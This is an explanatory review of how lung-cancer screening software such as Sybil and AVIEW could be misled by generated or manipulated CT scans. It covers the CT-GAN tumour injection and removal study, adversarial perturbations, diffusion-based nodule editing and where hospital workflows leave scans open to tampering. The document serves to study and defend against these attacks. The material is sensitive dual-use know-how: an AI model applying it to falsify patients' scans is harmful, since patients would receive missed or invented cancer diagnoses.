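# Adversarial vulnerability of automated lung-cancer screening models to generated or manipulated CT scans

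## How does automated lung-cancer screening work, and what counts as an attack on it?

Lung-cancer screening uses low-dose computed tomography (LDCT) to scan people who have no symptoms, mostly long-term smokers, and find tumours early enough for treatment to work well. LDCT is an X-ray scan that produces a three-dimensional image of the chest at a reduced radiation dose. Software increasingly analyses these images alongside radiologists, marking suspicious spots, measuring them and, in some systems, estimating the patient's risk of cancer over the coming years. An attack is a deliberate change to a scan that makes the software produce a wrong result about the patient. The attacker can add a generated tumour or erase a real one, or can alter a very large number of points in the image by amounts too small to see. Researchers have mostly tested both kinds of attack on research models and public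 data, and have rarely tested them directly on the products hospitals buy.

### From the scanner to the report

Radiologists look for pulmonary nodules on screening scans. These are rounded opacities in the lung up to 30 mm across (Liu, Setio and colleagues, 2020, *No Surprises*). Most nodules are harmless. Liu and colleagues report that 3.6% of screened people have a biopsy-proven malignant nodule.

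The patient holds one breath while the X-ray source circles the chest, and a computer reconstructs the measurements into a stack of slices. Together the slices form a grid of voxels, the three-dimensional counterparts of pixels. Each voxel holds one number, its brightness in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which air is about -1000 and water is 0. Reconstruction uses a filter, or kernel, that trades sharpness against noise. In Germany, the annex to the screening ordinance, the *Lungenkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung* (2024, Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg edition), requires a sharpening filter for the lungs and a smoothing one for the space between them. One examination therefore produces two versions of the same chest. The annex also sets the resolution at 0.8 to 1 mm and the voxel size at 70 to 80% of that, roughly 0.6 to 0.8 mm. With voxels of 0.7 mm, a nodule 6 mm wide fills about 330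 of the many millions in the scan.

Doctors decide what to do about a nodule largely from its size and its growth, which they express as the volume doubling time. If a nodule has volume V₁ on one scan and V₂ on another taken t days later, the doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln(V₂/V₁). Volume rises with the cube of the diameter, so a round nodule that doubles in volume becomes only 26% wider, for example from 6 mm to about 7.6 mm, a difference of about two voxels. Germany's environment ministry, the BMUV, explains in its *Notification of the Explanatory Memorandum to the Lung Cancer Screening Ordinance* (2024) that the radiologist should have the two previous screening scans to hand because the doubling time matters so much to the reading. An attacker could therefore change a patient's follow-up by making an existing nodule look slightly larger or smaller, without adding or removing one.

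The scanner writes the image in DICOM, the standard file format and protocol for medical images, and sends it to the PACS, the hospital system that stores and distributes them. The screening software takes a copy from there. Sybil, a risk model discussed below, automatically selects the thinnest series of slices, according to *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction*. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Sample IRB language for Sybil* describes the model as running on the hospital's own server behind the firewall. This keeps patient data inside the hospital but doesn't ensure that the file is unchanged since the scanner wrote it. A file altered in the PACS reaches both the software and the radiologist, while a file altered on its way from the PACS to the software misleads only the software.

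### Detectors, malignancy classifiers and whole-scan models

A nodule detector locates possible nodules in a CT scan. Most deep-learning detectors work in two stages, as Liu and colleagues describe. A candidate-generation network first searches the whole scan and marks anything that might be a nodule, which produces many false alarms. A false-positive-reduction network then examines each candidate and discards most of them. In the detector that Liu and colleagues built, the first stage proposed 100 candidates per scan, which included 100% of the nodules in one benchmark and 97.69% in another. The second stage judged each candidate from a cube of tissue 40 mm on a side. Because the system reports only candidates that pass both stages, an attacker can hide a nodule by defeating either one, but must get past both to cause a false alarm.

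At least one commercial product, AVIEW LCS from the Korean company Coreline Soft, has this design. *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* (Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues, 2025) tested it, and some Coreline Soft staff were co-authors. After the two detection stages, AVIEW outlines each nodule, partly by HU thresholds, and classifies it as solid, part-solid, nonsolid or calcified. The type helps determine the follow-up, so a patient can get the wrong follow-up if the software detects a nodule but misclassifies it.

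A malignancy classifier takes a nodule that a person or a detector has already located and returns the probability that it is cancer. Venkadesh and colleagues trained one on 16,077 nodules from a large American trial, using separate networks for two-dimensional and three-dimensional crops around the nodule, according to *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction*. Voxels outside the crop cannot affect the probability, and the classifier cannot assess a nodule that has not been located.

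Whole-scan risk models don't need to be given a nodule's location. The best-known is Sybil, from Mikhael and colleagues' *Sybil* (2023). It takes a single LDCT scan, without the patient's age, smoking history or any marks by a radiologist, and estimates the risk of lung cancer within one year, within two years, and so on up to six. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Open-source DL model does well for identifying lung cancer risk*, the scores for a 54-year-old heavy smoker with a 1.5 cm nodule ran from 13.1% for the first year to 31.2% for six years.

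*Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sybil computes its risk scores. A 3D ResNet18, a common image-recognition network adapted to volumes, turns the scan into features. One branch then keeps the strongest responses, while an attention branch learns how much weight to give each region. The developers trained the attention branch to favour areas that experts had outlined. The model then computes a base risk y₀ and a non-negative addition Oⱼ for each year, so the risk within i years is yᵢ = y₀ + O₁ + … + Oᵢ. The base risk correlates almost perfectly with the later scores, which suggests that a change to the scan that moves one score will usually move the others too.

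Mikhael and colleagues developed Sybil on the American trial's scans and validated it on 6,282 held-out scans from the same trial, 8,821 from Massachusetts General Hospital and 12,280 from Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For cancer within one year, the AUCs were 0.92, 0.86 and 0.94, respectively. Results were weaker in other populations. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* reports a one-year AUC of 0.666 in hospital patients with persistent nodules, many of whom were scanned with contrast agent. Leaving out the contrast scans raised it only to 0.678. The study that AuntMinnie covered found an AUC of 0.56 for future cancers in people who had smoked little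 or never. All of these figures come from unaltered scans, so they don't show how Sybil behaves under attack.

Sybil is an open-source research model, not a commercial product, but 25 hospitals in 11 countries have deployed it, according to CHEST Physician's *AI tools like Sybil poised to improve lung cancer screening risk prediction*. Anyone can download the model, including someone who wants to attack it.

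### The shared data sets

Most of this work uses a handful of public collections. LIDC-IDRI is a set of chest CT scans with nodules marked by four radiologists, who often disagreed. Liu and colleagues note that all four accepted only 928 of 2,669 suspected findings as nodules of at least 3 mm. The LUNA16 detection challenge uses 888 of these scans, with 1,186 labelled nodules. The National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) supplied the scans for Sybil and for the classifier by Venkadesh and colleagues. LUNA25 is newer and has 4,069 scans. The LIDC-IDRI labels record radiologists' judgements, whereas LUNA25 confirmed each cancer by biopsy and each benign nodule by two years without change.

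The reuse of these datasets helps attackers. Coreline Soft trained AVIEW's detection algorithm on LUNA16, so someone without access to the product can train an imitation on the same scans. Researchers also use these datasets to train generative models that add and remove nodules; Sobieski and colleagues trained theirs on the NLST. Reuse also weakens the evidence about attacks. Liu and colleagues call the quantity and diversity of LIDC-IDRI highly limited, and ten successful attacks on models trained and tested on its scans provide much weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations would.

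### How hospitals use the software

Germany has the clearest official account of how automated screening works. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *First signals from Germany's lung cancer screening*, screening became a statutory health-insurance benefit there on 1 April 2026 for people aged 50 to 75 with at least 25 years of smoking and 15 pack-years (a pack-year is a pack of 20 cigarettes a day for a year). The software is compulsory and has to detect nodules, measure their volume and calculate their doubling time. The radiologist must read the scan first without the software and then with it (second-reader mode), because the federal environment ministry (BMUV) wants the first reading to be free of the software's influence. If the radiologist then judges the scan normal, the reading ends. If the scan needs monitoring or further diagnosis, a second radiologist reads it independently in the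 same order, and the two agree on the result. The ministry expected around 30% of scans to need monitoring.

A legal duty to use software does not by itself set a standard for how well the software must perform. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the CE mark, which a product needs for the European market, does not guarantee performance, and that standard performance criteria for screening software do not yet exist.

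In concurrent reading, the radiologist sees the software's marks from the start. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a recent meta-analysis, found that radiologists detected more nodules with the software in both modes, but it could not compare the modes directly. Four of the five studies that counted false alarms per scan recorded more with the software.

Triage gives the software the most control, because it decides which scans a radiologist reads at all. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening*, a review of a decade of evidence, describes a simulation in which radiologists read only the scans that the software had flagged. Mean interpretation time fell from 164 to 143 seconds, and the recall rate fell from 22.1% to 20.8%. It also reports that data from two European screening trials, 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN and the UK trial, suggest that commercial software can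 do better than radiologists at ruling out negative baseline scans. These results are promising for workload, but most validation studies are retrospective and often use enriched or controlled data sets, according to another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Low-Dose Computed Tomography Lung Cancer Screening*.

The safeguards an attack must get past depend on how the software is used. Under the German rule, a radiologist looks at the scan before the software marks anything, so an invisible change that stops the software from marking a nodule doesn't affect that first reading. Erasing a nodule hides it from the radiologist too, and because a normal result needs no second reader, only one person has a chance to catch the change before the scan is reported as normal. Adding a nodule would bring in a second radiologist, but they would see the same false image. In triage, a radiologist may never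 see a scan that the software wrongly rules out.

### What counts as an attack

An attack is defined by what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In screening, the attacker usually wants the model to miss a cancer or raise a false alarm, or, with a risk model, to give a score that is too low or too high. The attacker may target one patient or many.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and can calculate how each voxel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the parameters. They may be able to submit scans and see the model's outputs, or they may have only a public data set and a substitute model trained on it. Sybil is open to white-box attacks because its developers published it. For a closed product such as AVIEW, only black-box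 attacks are realistic unless someone steals the model.

The attacks relevant here alter a scan after it is reconstructed and before anyone reads it. Whether an outsider could do this depends on the security of the hospital's network. Tampering with training data or the scanner itself would take a different kind of access and call for different defences.

A generated edit is a visible, anatomically plausible change made by a generative model. The two most studied edits are injection, which adds a nodule the patient does not have, and removal, which erases one the patient has. Many methods use inpainting, which blanks out a small region and fills it to match its surroundings. If x is the original scan, g the generated tissue and m a mask equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, the edited scan is m·g + (1 − m)·x, so everything outside the region is unchanged. The attacker does not need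 to know anything about the screening model, because the edit falsifies the scan itself, whether a person or a model reads it.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to many voxels, computed to alter a model's output while the image looks the same to a person. Let f be the model, x the original scan, y the correct answer and L a measure of the model's error. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible without changing any voxel's intensity by more than epsilon, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model maps a range of 1,400 Hounsfield units (HU) onto that scale, an epsilon of 0.01 lets each voxel change by up to 14 HU.

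Suppose a patient has a 12 mm cancer. An attacker could erase it from the scan and fill the gap with healthy-looking lung. The detector would then report no nodule, which is correct for the image but wrong for the patient. The attacker could instead add a perturbation that leaves the cancer visible to any radiologist. A detector that reports no nodule would then be wrong about the image as well as the patient. A better model could in principle resist the perturbation, but even a model that reads images better might not detect a perfect removal, because the image no longer contains evidence of the cancer. An earlier scan, traces of the editing, or proof that the file has changed since the scanner wrote it could expose the removal.

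The two categories can overlap. Liu and colleagues trained a generator that draws synthetic nodules from a short numerical code, then searched for small changes to the code that made their detector miss the nodules. The nodules looked alike before and after the search, but the detector's confidence dropped sharply. They fit both categories because they were generated edits, plainly visible in the image, and the detector still misjudged the image. Not every edit is an attack, however. Sobieski and colleagues removed and inserted nodules to find out what Sybil responds to, and Liu and colleagues made their difficult nodules to train a more robust detector.

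Models can also fail badly with no attacker present. Mao and colleagues ran the AVIEW software on the scans of 300 people screened in Tianjin, China, and changed only the reconstruction. The software recognised 77.5% of the scans that contained a solid or part-solid nodule large enough to guide follow-up when a medium-soft kernel was used, but only 31.5% with a sharp kernel. With the sharp kernel it still found 82.0% of the nodules, compared with 87.4% with the medium-soft kernel, but it assigned many of them to the wrong type. Among the nodules that could be compared, it agreed with the radiologists on the type of 50 of 57 with the medium-soft kernel and 11 of 62 with the sharp kernel.

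Sybil seems steadier. In *Significance of Image Reconstruction Parameters for Future Lung Cancer Risk Prediction*, Simon, Graur, Chang and colleagues compared pairs of NLST scans that differed in filter or slice thickness. They found no significant difference in AUC for either change alone, though the best and worst combinations did differ for cancers in years two to four. This is weak evidence about resistance to attack, because a different filter or a noisy scan isn't designed to cause an error. An adversarial perturbation is found by searching for the worst change within a set limit, so a model can do well on average over random noise and still fail on a pattern the search finds. AUC also measures how well a model ranks a whole group of patients, so it can stay steady while individual scores change, and an attacker may need to change only one patient's score.

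## What happens when a tumour is generated into a scan or removed from it?

The best evidence on generated edits still comes from one experiment. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, trained neural networks to add lung nodules to CT scans and to erase them, then gave the altered scans to three radiologists and a cancer-detection model. When the radiologists didn't know about the tampering, they and the model nearly always reached the wrong conclusion about the patient. The study was small, the detection model is now old, and some of the paper's results appear in two conflicting versions.

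### How CT-GAN fills a hole in a scan

CT-GAN uses generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into an image. The discriminator D receives either a real image x or a generated one and returns the probability that it is real. Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues (2022), in *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks*, a review of GANs in cancer imaging, write the contest as

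min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E is the average over many images. The first term is high when D recognises real images as real, and the second is high when it recognises generated images as generated. D's training pushes the sum up and G's training pushes it down. In theory they end in a draw, with generated images following the same distribution as real ones and D answering 1/2 every time. Osuala and colleagues note that getting this to happen in practice was still an open research problem.

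A conditional GAN gives both networks extra information, which in CT-GAN is the tissue around the edit. Mirsky and colleagues cut a 32-voxel-wide cube from the scan and blank a 16-voxel-wide cube at its centre. The generator fills this hole, and the discriminator receives the blanked cube with either the original tissue or the generator's version. If the generator produces a realistic nodule but cuts off a blood vessel at the edge of the hole, the discriminator can use the mismatch to reject it, so the generator learns to produce tissue that connects with the patient's surrounding tissue.

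Filling in part of a small cube is much easier than generating a whole scan. A chest CT can have more than 157 million voxels, and Mirsky and colleagues put the limit for the GANs of the time at about 2 million pixels. The cube has 32,768 voxels, and the network has to generate only 4,096 of them. The patient's own scan supplies everything outside that region, so the network doesn't have to learn where the heart goes or how the ribs curve. Mirsky and colleagues also tried a CycleGAN, which translates images from one class to another (here from healthy to cancerous), but it couldn't produce realistic cancers in three dimensions.

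The generator fills the hole based on the examples it was trained on, so injection and removal need separate networks. The injection network was trained on the 169 nodules in the LIDC-IDRI training scans that were 10 to 16 mm across. Most nodules under 8 mm are benign, so a network trained on nodules of every size would often have generated ones that no doctor would act on. The removal network was trained on 867 benign spots under 3 mm, in scans where the radiologists had marked no nodules. It therefore fills the hole left by a tumour with ordinary lung tissue, perhaps with a harmless speck in it. Flipped, shifted and rotated copies increased the training sets to 11,323 examples for injection and 58,089 for removal, but all the injection examples come from the same 169 nodules.

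Each network took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card, and an edit takes milliseconds. Mirsky and colleagues found that they could also simulate growth from one scan to the next by giving the network a target nodule size. They didn't include this in the version they tested, so the experiment doesn't show whether a false doubling time would convince anyone.

### The blind trial

Mirsky and colleagues altered 70 of the 100 LIDC-IDRI scans used in the test. In the blind trial, the radiologists read 80 scans without knowing about the attack: 30 with injected nodules, 30 with nodules removed and 20 untouched. They spent about ten minutes on each. The model that won the 2017 Data Science Bowl, a lung-cancer prediction contest on Kaggle, analysed the same scans.

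On the untouched scans, the radiologists and the model diagnosed no healthy patient with cancer and found 97.5% of the patients who had it, which is consistent with one miss in 40 readings. Poor skill at reading scans therefore can't explain their errors on the altered ones.

The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with injected nodules and judged 94% of the patients with removed nodules to be healthy. Mirsky and colleagues also scored every nodule separately, but the per-patient result determines whether someone goes on to further tests. A patient with several injected nodules will be misdiagnosed if even one of them is convincing.

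The radiologists' consensus was that a third of the injected nodules called for immediate surgery or biopsy and that all of them needed follow-up. More experienced radiologists rated the nodules as more malignant, although with only three readers this may be chance. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, noting some noise near the site of one removal. Mirsky and colleagues also show two cases where the attack failed. In one, too much added noise made the erased area look like a ground-glass cancer, a hazy kind of tumour. In the other, a radiologist overlooked an injected nodule.

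### The open trial, and which figures stand

For the remaining 20 scans, the radiologists knew about the attack and had to look for it. They still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with injected tumours and 87% of those with removed tumours, according to the paper's introduction. The results section gives these rates as 70% and 90%, and its figures for the blind trial are also slightly higher than the introduction's.

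The difference seems to come from the model. Working back from the percentages gives whole numbers of readings if the open trial had five scans of each kind of edit, and if the results section counts the model as a fourth reader that was wrong every time:

| Trial and edit | Three radiologists | Radiologists and model |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, injection | 89 of 90 (99%) | 119 of 120 (99.2%) |
| Blind, removal | 85 of 90 (94%) | 115 of 120 (95.8%) |
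| Open, injection | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Open, removal | 13 of 15 (87%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

Mirsky and colleagues don't explain this, but all four pairs of figures are consistent with it. The radiologists' own rates are the right measure for human readers. Including the model in the average makes least sense in the open trial, because a warning can change how a radiologist reads a scan but not how the model does.

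Another conflict is harder to resolve. Mirsky and colleagues write that the attack fooled the model every time, but their detailed table appears to list only 26 successful removals out of 30 for the model, along with 30 successful injections out of 30. The model's row is identical to the third radiologist's, which could be a copying error. That wouldn't explain why the same table gives 81 successful removals out of 90 for the radiologists, when the stated 94% requires 85.

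In the abstract on the website of USENIX, which published the paper, Mirsky and colleagues call the radiologists and the model "highly susceptible" but give no rates. In an earlier draft, they went further and claimed that neither could tell tampered scans from real ones. They wrote that draft while the evaluation was still under way, describing 50 altered and 50 authentic scans and reporting that radiologists missed 96% of removed cancers. The final paper's design and figures replace these. For the model, the paper supports 30 successful injections out of 30 and at least 26 successful removals out of 30. For radiologists who had no warning, it supports success rates of 99% for injection and between 90% and 94% for removal.

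The warning helped the radiologists detect injections, and one radiologist spotted a recurring pattern that revealed several of them. Overall, their accuracy was 61% for injections and 39% for removals, which were harder to find because there was no suspicious object to examine. They also suspected tampering in many places where nothing had changed, and reported low confidence in their answers. Mirsky and colleagues conclude that a radiologist who expects to be wrong this often may choose not to report a suspicion.

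### Why pasted nodules failed

An attacker might not need a neural network if copying a real tumour from one scan into another worked as well. Mirsky and colleagues tested this by automatically pasting nodules into scans and asking one of the three radiologists to tell the altered scans from the authentic ones. In about two hours, the radiologist identified every altered scan but wrongly labelled three authentic ones as fake. The pasted nodules cut through airways, had edges that didn't line up and had a different noise texture from the surrounding tissue.

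Mirsky and colleagues contrast pasted nodules with CT-GAN, which they say succeeds nearly every time. But that near-perfect rate comes from the blind trial, whereas the radiologist who looked at the pasted nodules knew that some scans were fake and had already seen scans altered by CT-GAN. The open trial, where 60% of injections still succeeded, is a fairer comparison. CT-GAN still does much better than pasting, but by less than they imply. The result applies only to automatic pasting, and a skilled person editing by hand might hide the joins.

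### How far the result reaches

The open trial is too small to give a precise rate. If the 15 readings of injected scans were independent, a success rate of 9 in 15 would be compatible with a true rate from about 32% to 84%. The real uncertainty is greater, because three people read the same five scans. The blind trial gives a more precise estimate, although even 30 successes out of 30 against the model are compatible with a true rate as low as 88%. The networks' training scans and the test scans came from the same collection, so the experiment is weak evidence about scans from another hospital or scanner.

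The larger gap is that Mirsky and colleagues tested only one model, and current models take different inputs. If a nodule is erased, the classifier by Venkadesh and colleagues has nothing to assess. Neither does PanCan2b, a risk calculator that uses characteristics of the nodule, the scan and the patient, according to *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025). Sybil could still respond to signs of disease elsewhere in the lungs, so we can't infer from the attack's success against the Kaggle winner how much Sybil's score would fall.

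More accurate models will not necessarily resist injection better, since they should detect a convincing fake nodule more reliably. Whether they would resist removal better is less certain. A more sensitive model might detect traces left by an imperfect edit, but nobody has trained screening models to treat such traces as a sign of cancer.

The study drew official attention quickly, partly because Mirsky and colleagues had also intercepted scans inside a working hospital, with its permission. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) circulated a briefing, *Medical Device Image Tampering*, in July 2019, a month before the conference. It describes software that tampers with CT and MRI scanning equipment, which is slightly misleading because CT-GAN changes only the image, after the scanner has produced it.

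### From small cubes to whole chests

CT-GAN worked on a small cube because GANs in 2019 couldn't handle much more. Diffusion models have since removed much of that limit. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that developers have mixed into real scans. To generate a scan, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps. In a recent variant called rectified flow, the mixture of a scan x and noise n at time t is (1 − t)·x + t·n, and the network learns the direction from x to n. Generation follows that direction in reverse, from t = 1 to t = 0. The path is nearly straight, so this takes few steps. Many CT generators do this on a compressed version of the scan, called a latent, then expand the result to full size.

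*CTForensics* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes images from ten CT generators. Four are GANs, including CT-GAN, and six are diffusion models. Three of the diffusion models, GenerateCT, MedSyn and Text2CT, produce a CT from a written description like those in radiology reports. The closest successor to CT-GAN is a version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, that other researchers fine-tuned on medical scans to add and remove tumours. Li and colleagues built the collection to test forensic detectors and didn't measure whether the images mislead a screening model.

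Generating a whole chest brings back the anatomical problems that CT-GAN avoided. In *LAND*, Oliveras, Marí and colleagues (2025) use one mid-range graphics card to generate volumes of 256 × 256 × 256 voxels, 512 times as many as in CT-GAN's cube, with or without nodules. When they gave the model only the nodule positions, the anatomy came out wrong, so they had to supply an outline of the lungs as well. The voxels are 1 mm wide, coarser than the roughly 0.6 to 0.8 mm that the German screening rules imply, so the resolution alone would make such a scan stand out in a German programme.

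Like CT-GAN, other models change only part of a patient's scan. *Lung-DDPM+* (2025) generates nodules in healthy slices from 252 NLST participants. Its purpose was to test software that outlines nodules, but it also shows that the technique now extends to low-dose screening scans.

Developers also have much finer control over what a generated scan shows. *CONFLUX* (Van Puyvelde, Gulluk and colleagues, 2026) generates a chest CT to match a chosen age, sex, reconstruction kernel and set of 18 possible findings. *MedSyn2* (2026) combines text with outlines of the structures to draw. *Knowledge-Guided 3D CT Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, lists models that produce CT from an MRI scan or from the shape of the body's surface. CT-GAN, by comparison, let the user control a nodule's approximate size but little else.

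Van Puyvelde and colleagues report a Fréchet distance of 32.3 for CONFLUX, against 74.6 for MAISI, an earlier model. This measure compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones, and lower is better. It doesn't show whether a radiologist or a screening model would accept any particular scan. The researchers also trained CONFLUX further by rewarding it when a classifier recognised the requested findings in its output. This makes the scans match the request more closely, as judged by that classifier, but it isn't independent evidence that other models would detect the same findings.

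Generating a whole scan may be of limited use to an attacker who wants to change a real patient's diagnosis, because the ribs, vessels and old scars won't match the patient's previous scans. Mirsky and colleagues made a similar point in 2019 about replacing a scan with one of a different body. Editing a small region remains the more plausible method, and diffusion models mainly offer more control over edits that CT-GAN could already make. A wholly generated scan is better suited to inventing a patient, for example to falsify research data, which is one of the motives Mirsky and colleagues list.

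### Have screening models been tested on generated scans?

The closest published test involves general-purpose models and single slices. In *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs*, Tushar and Rubin (2026) investigated whether a hospital could use generated scans to choose between vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. They gave five such models 85,021 generated slices and 26,085 real ones, and asked whether there was a nodule, which lobe of the lung it was in and how large it was. The generated slices came from a public data set. Its developers had placed the outlines of real nodules into real patients' scans, then redrawn each slice with a generative model while keeping the layout of the patient's chest.

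The five models ranked in almost the same order on generated and real slices for nodule presence and size, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. For the lobe, the correlation was 0.80, and the model that came first on generated slices was never the best on real ones. The data set also included pairs in which the same nodule appears in its original scan and in a scan from another source. Accuracy on nodule presence varied more with the nodule than with the scan around it, which suggests that a convincing nodule would remain convincing in many patients.

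These results are only weak evidence about screening software, because the models were poor at the task. Without a marker drawn around the nodule, the best model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on slices with and without a nodule) of about 0.65, whether the nodules were real or generated. Guessing gives 0.5. A model this weak may treat real and generated nodules alike because it can barely detect either. A dedicated detector is far more sensitive and could react to small flaws in a generated image that don't affect these models.

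The Virtual Lung Screening Trial, cited in *Tri-Reader* (2026), a paper describing an open pipeline for marking nodules, simulated lung-cancer detection by computer and was inspired by the NLST. Such simulations are designed to evaluate detection under controlled conditions, not to deceive anyone. No published study appears to have run Sybil, AVIEW or another deployed system on wholly generated three-dimensional scans to see whether it treats them as scans of real patients. For Sybil, the nodule edits that Sobieski and colleagues made in real screening scans with a diffusion model are closer to CT-GAN's experiment.

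## What in a scan does a current screening model respond to?

Sybil's risk score responds to nodules, but also to the rest of the chest and sometimes to objects unrelated to cancer. Sobieski and colleagues showed this by erasing nodules from some screening scans, adding them to others and recording how the score changed. They were auditing the model, so they didn't measure how often such edits would mislead a doctor. Their results are still the closest evidence on how tampering would affect a current risk model.

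### How a diffusion bridge edits a scan

Sobieski and colleagues used a single network, a diffusion bridge, to both add and remove nodules, whereas CT-GAN needed a separate network for each task. A diffusion bridge starts from a damaged version of a real image instead of pure noise and works back towards the intact one. Here the damage is a blanked-out region, and the network changes nothing outside it.

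The researchers trained the bridge on small cubes from about 28,000 NLST scans, blanking out random blobs that covered up to 40% of each cube. They didn't give it the locations of the nodules. Nodules rarely take up more than 0.1% of the lung, so nearly everything the bridge learned to fill in was ordinary tissue. So when they blank out a nodule, the bridge fills the hole with healthy-looking lung.

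For the same reason, the network would rarely generate a nodule by itself. To add one, the researchers copy a real nodule from another patient and paste it into the scan. Mirsky and colleagues found that simple pasting leaves visible seams. To hide the seam, Sobieski and colleagues mix a moderate amount of noise into the pasted region and have the network remove the noise, which leaves the nodule's shape and density largely intact. If they add too little noise, the seam stays visible, and if they add too much, the nodule turns into something else.

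They justify this with a theorem that Verdú published in 2009. Suppose p is the distribution of real scans and q the distribution of scans with a pasted nodule. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how different they are, and after both have been through the same noising process up to time t,

D(pₜ‖qₜ) = D(p₀‖q₀) − ½ ∫₀ᵗ J(s) ds

where J is never negative. The difference can therefore only shrink as the noise increases. At some point a noisy pasted scan looks enough like a noisy real one that a network trained only on real scans can clean up both.

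### Dividing the risk between two nodules

Sobieski and colleagues measured Sybil's base risk p as a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which separate influences can add up without the total passing 100%. For a scan with N nodules, they built all 2ᴺ versions, with every combination of nodules kept or erased, and ran Sybil on each. They then fitted the equation

logit ≈ μ + Σ φᵢnᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼnᵢnⱼ

Here nᵢ is 1 if nodule i is present and 0 if it is removed, φᵢ is that nodule's own effect, φᵢⱼ is the interaction between nodules i and j, and μ is the background, the score of the scan with all nodules removed.

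The method for finding these effects extends Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Take an invented patient with two nodules, A and B:

| Version of the scan | Logit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither nodule | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| A only | −1.0 | 26.9% |
| B only | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| Both nodules | −0.8 | 31.0% |

Adding only nodule A to the scan with neither nodule raises the logit by 2.0, and adding only nodule B raises it by 0.5. If the effects added up, the scan with both would have a logit of −0.5. Its logit is −0.8, so the interaction is −0.3.

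An ordinary Shapley value averages a nodule's effect over every order in which the nodules could appear, with no separate term for the interaction. A adds 2.0 if it comes first and 1.7 if it comes second, for an average of 1.85. B adds 0.5 if first and 0.2 if second, for an average of 0.35. These averages sum to 2.2, the whole rise from −3.0 to −0.8, and each includes half of the interaction. The version that Sobieski and colleagues used keeps the interaction separate.

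They also calculated the share of the risk that comes from the nodules, which for this patient is (31.0 − 4.7)/31.0, or 85%. Erasing B alone would lower the risk only from 31.0% to 26.9%, because A accounts for most of it.

In most of the real scans, the sum of the nodules' separate effects matched Sybil's output almost perfectly, and interactions between nodules explained nearly all of the remainder. Most exceptions involved very large nodules, which the bridge did not replace well. Sobieski and colleagues conclude that Sybil treats nodules as separate units and adds up their effects.

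The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A scan with one nodule has only two versions, so a background term plus one nodule effect will always fit both results exactly. With two nodules, including the interaction again guarantees an exact fit, as in the table. LUNA25, the larger of the two collections tested, has 6,163 nodules in 4,069 scans, or about 1.5 per scan, so the equation was certain to fit many of the scans. Only scans with three or more nodules test the full equation, and the reported results pool them with scans that have fewer.

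### Were the edits good enough?

The method works only if Sybil is reacting to the missing nodule and not to a flaw in the repair. Two board-certified radiologists tried to distinguish 20 cubes of real healthy lung tissue from 20 cubes with a nodule removed. Their accuracy was 57%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and they tended to call everything real. If both judged every cube, the result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 46% to 68%, so they may have a modest ability to spot the repairs. The task was easier in one respect than the one in CT-GAN's open trial, because the suspect region was always in the middle of the cube and the radiologists didn't have to search a whole chest.

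For added nodules, the radiologists compared 110 pairs of original and edited scans across eleven noise levels, which is only ten pairs per level if the researchers divided them evenly. At the level the researchers chose, the nodules kept their original properties and showed no visible flaws.

Sybil might still pick up traces of editing that people can't see. To test this, the researchers used the bridge to regenerate random regions of lung that contained no nodule and that Sybil's attention branch had not singled out. The score hardly changed, which suggests that Sybil doesn't react to the regeneration itself or to every small change in the lung. But the control deliberately excluded the regions to which Sybil gives most weight, where traces of editing would be most likely to matter.

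### Nodules, background and ECG electrodes

The confirmed cancers in LUNA25 fell into two groups. Nodules largely determined Sybil's risk score in one group but contributed almost nothing in the other, where Sybil would have given nearly the same score without the tumour. The second group was large enough to form a clear peak in the distribution, and Sobieski and colleagues say that Sybil "frequently ignores known lesions". Nodules contributed more to the score in their second collection, 243 scans from 145 patients with more severe disease.

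Sybil correctly gave one patient with cancer a high risk score, but erasing all of the patient's nodules would have barely changed it. The nodules individually lowered the score, and their interaction raised it by about the same amount. If a scan had only two such nodules, the equation implies that erasing one would lower the score and erasing both would bring it back up. In another patient, whose cancer risk Sybil badly underestimated, two nodules near the edge of the lung accounted for only 11% of the predicted risk.

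The nodule that contributed most to Sybil's score could also change between scans of the same patient. In a patient without cancer, nodules accounted for 78% of the predicted risk, most of it from one lesion with a dense centre and hazy edges. Such a lesion can be a sign of invasive cancer or of pneumonia, so a high score was defensible. In the follow-up scans, however, a different nodule contributed most to the score and the first contributed little.

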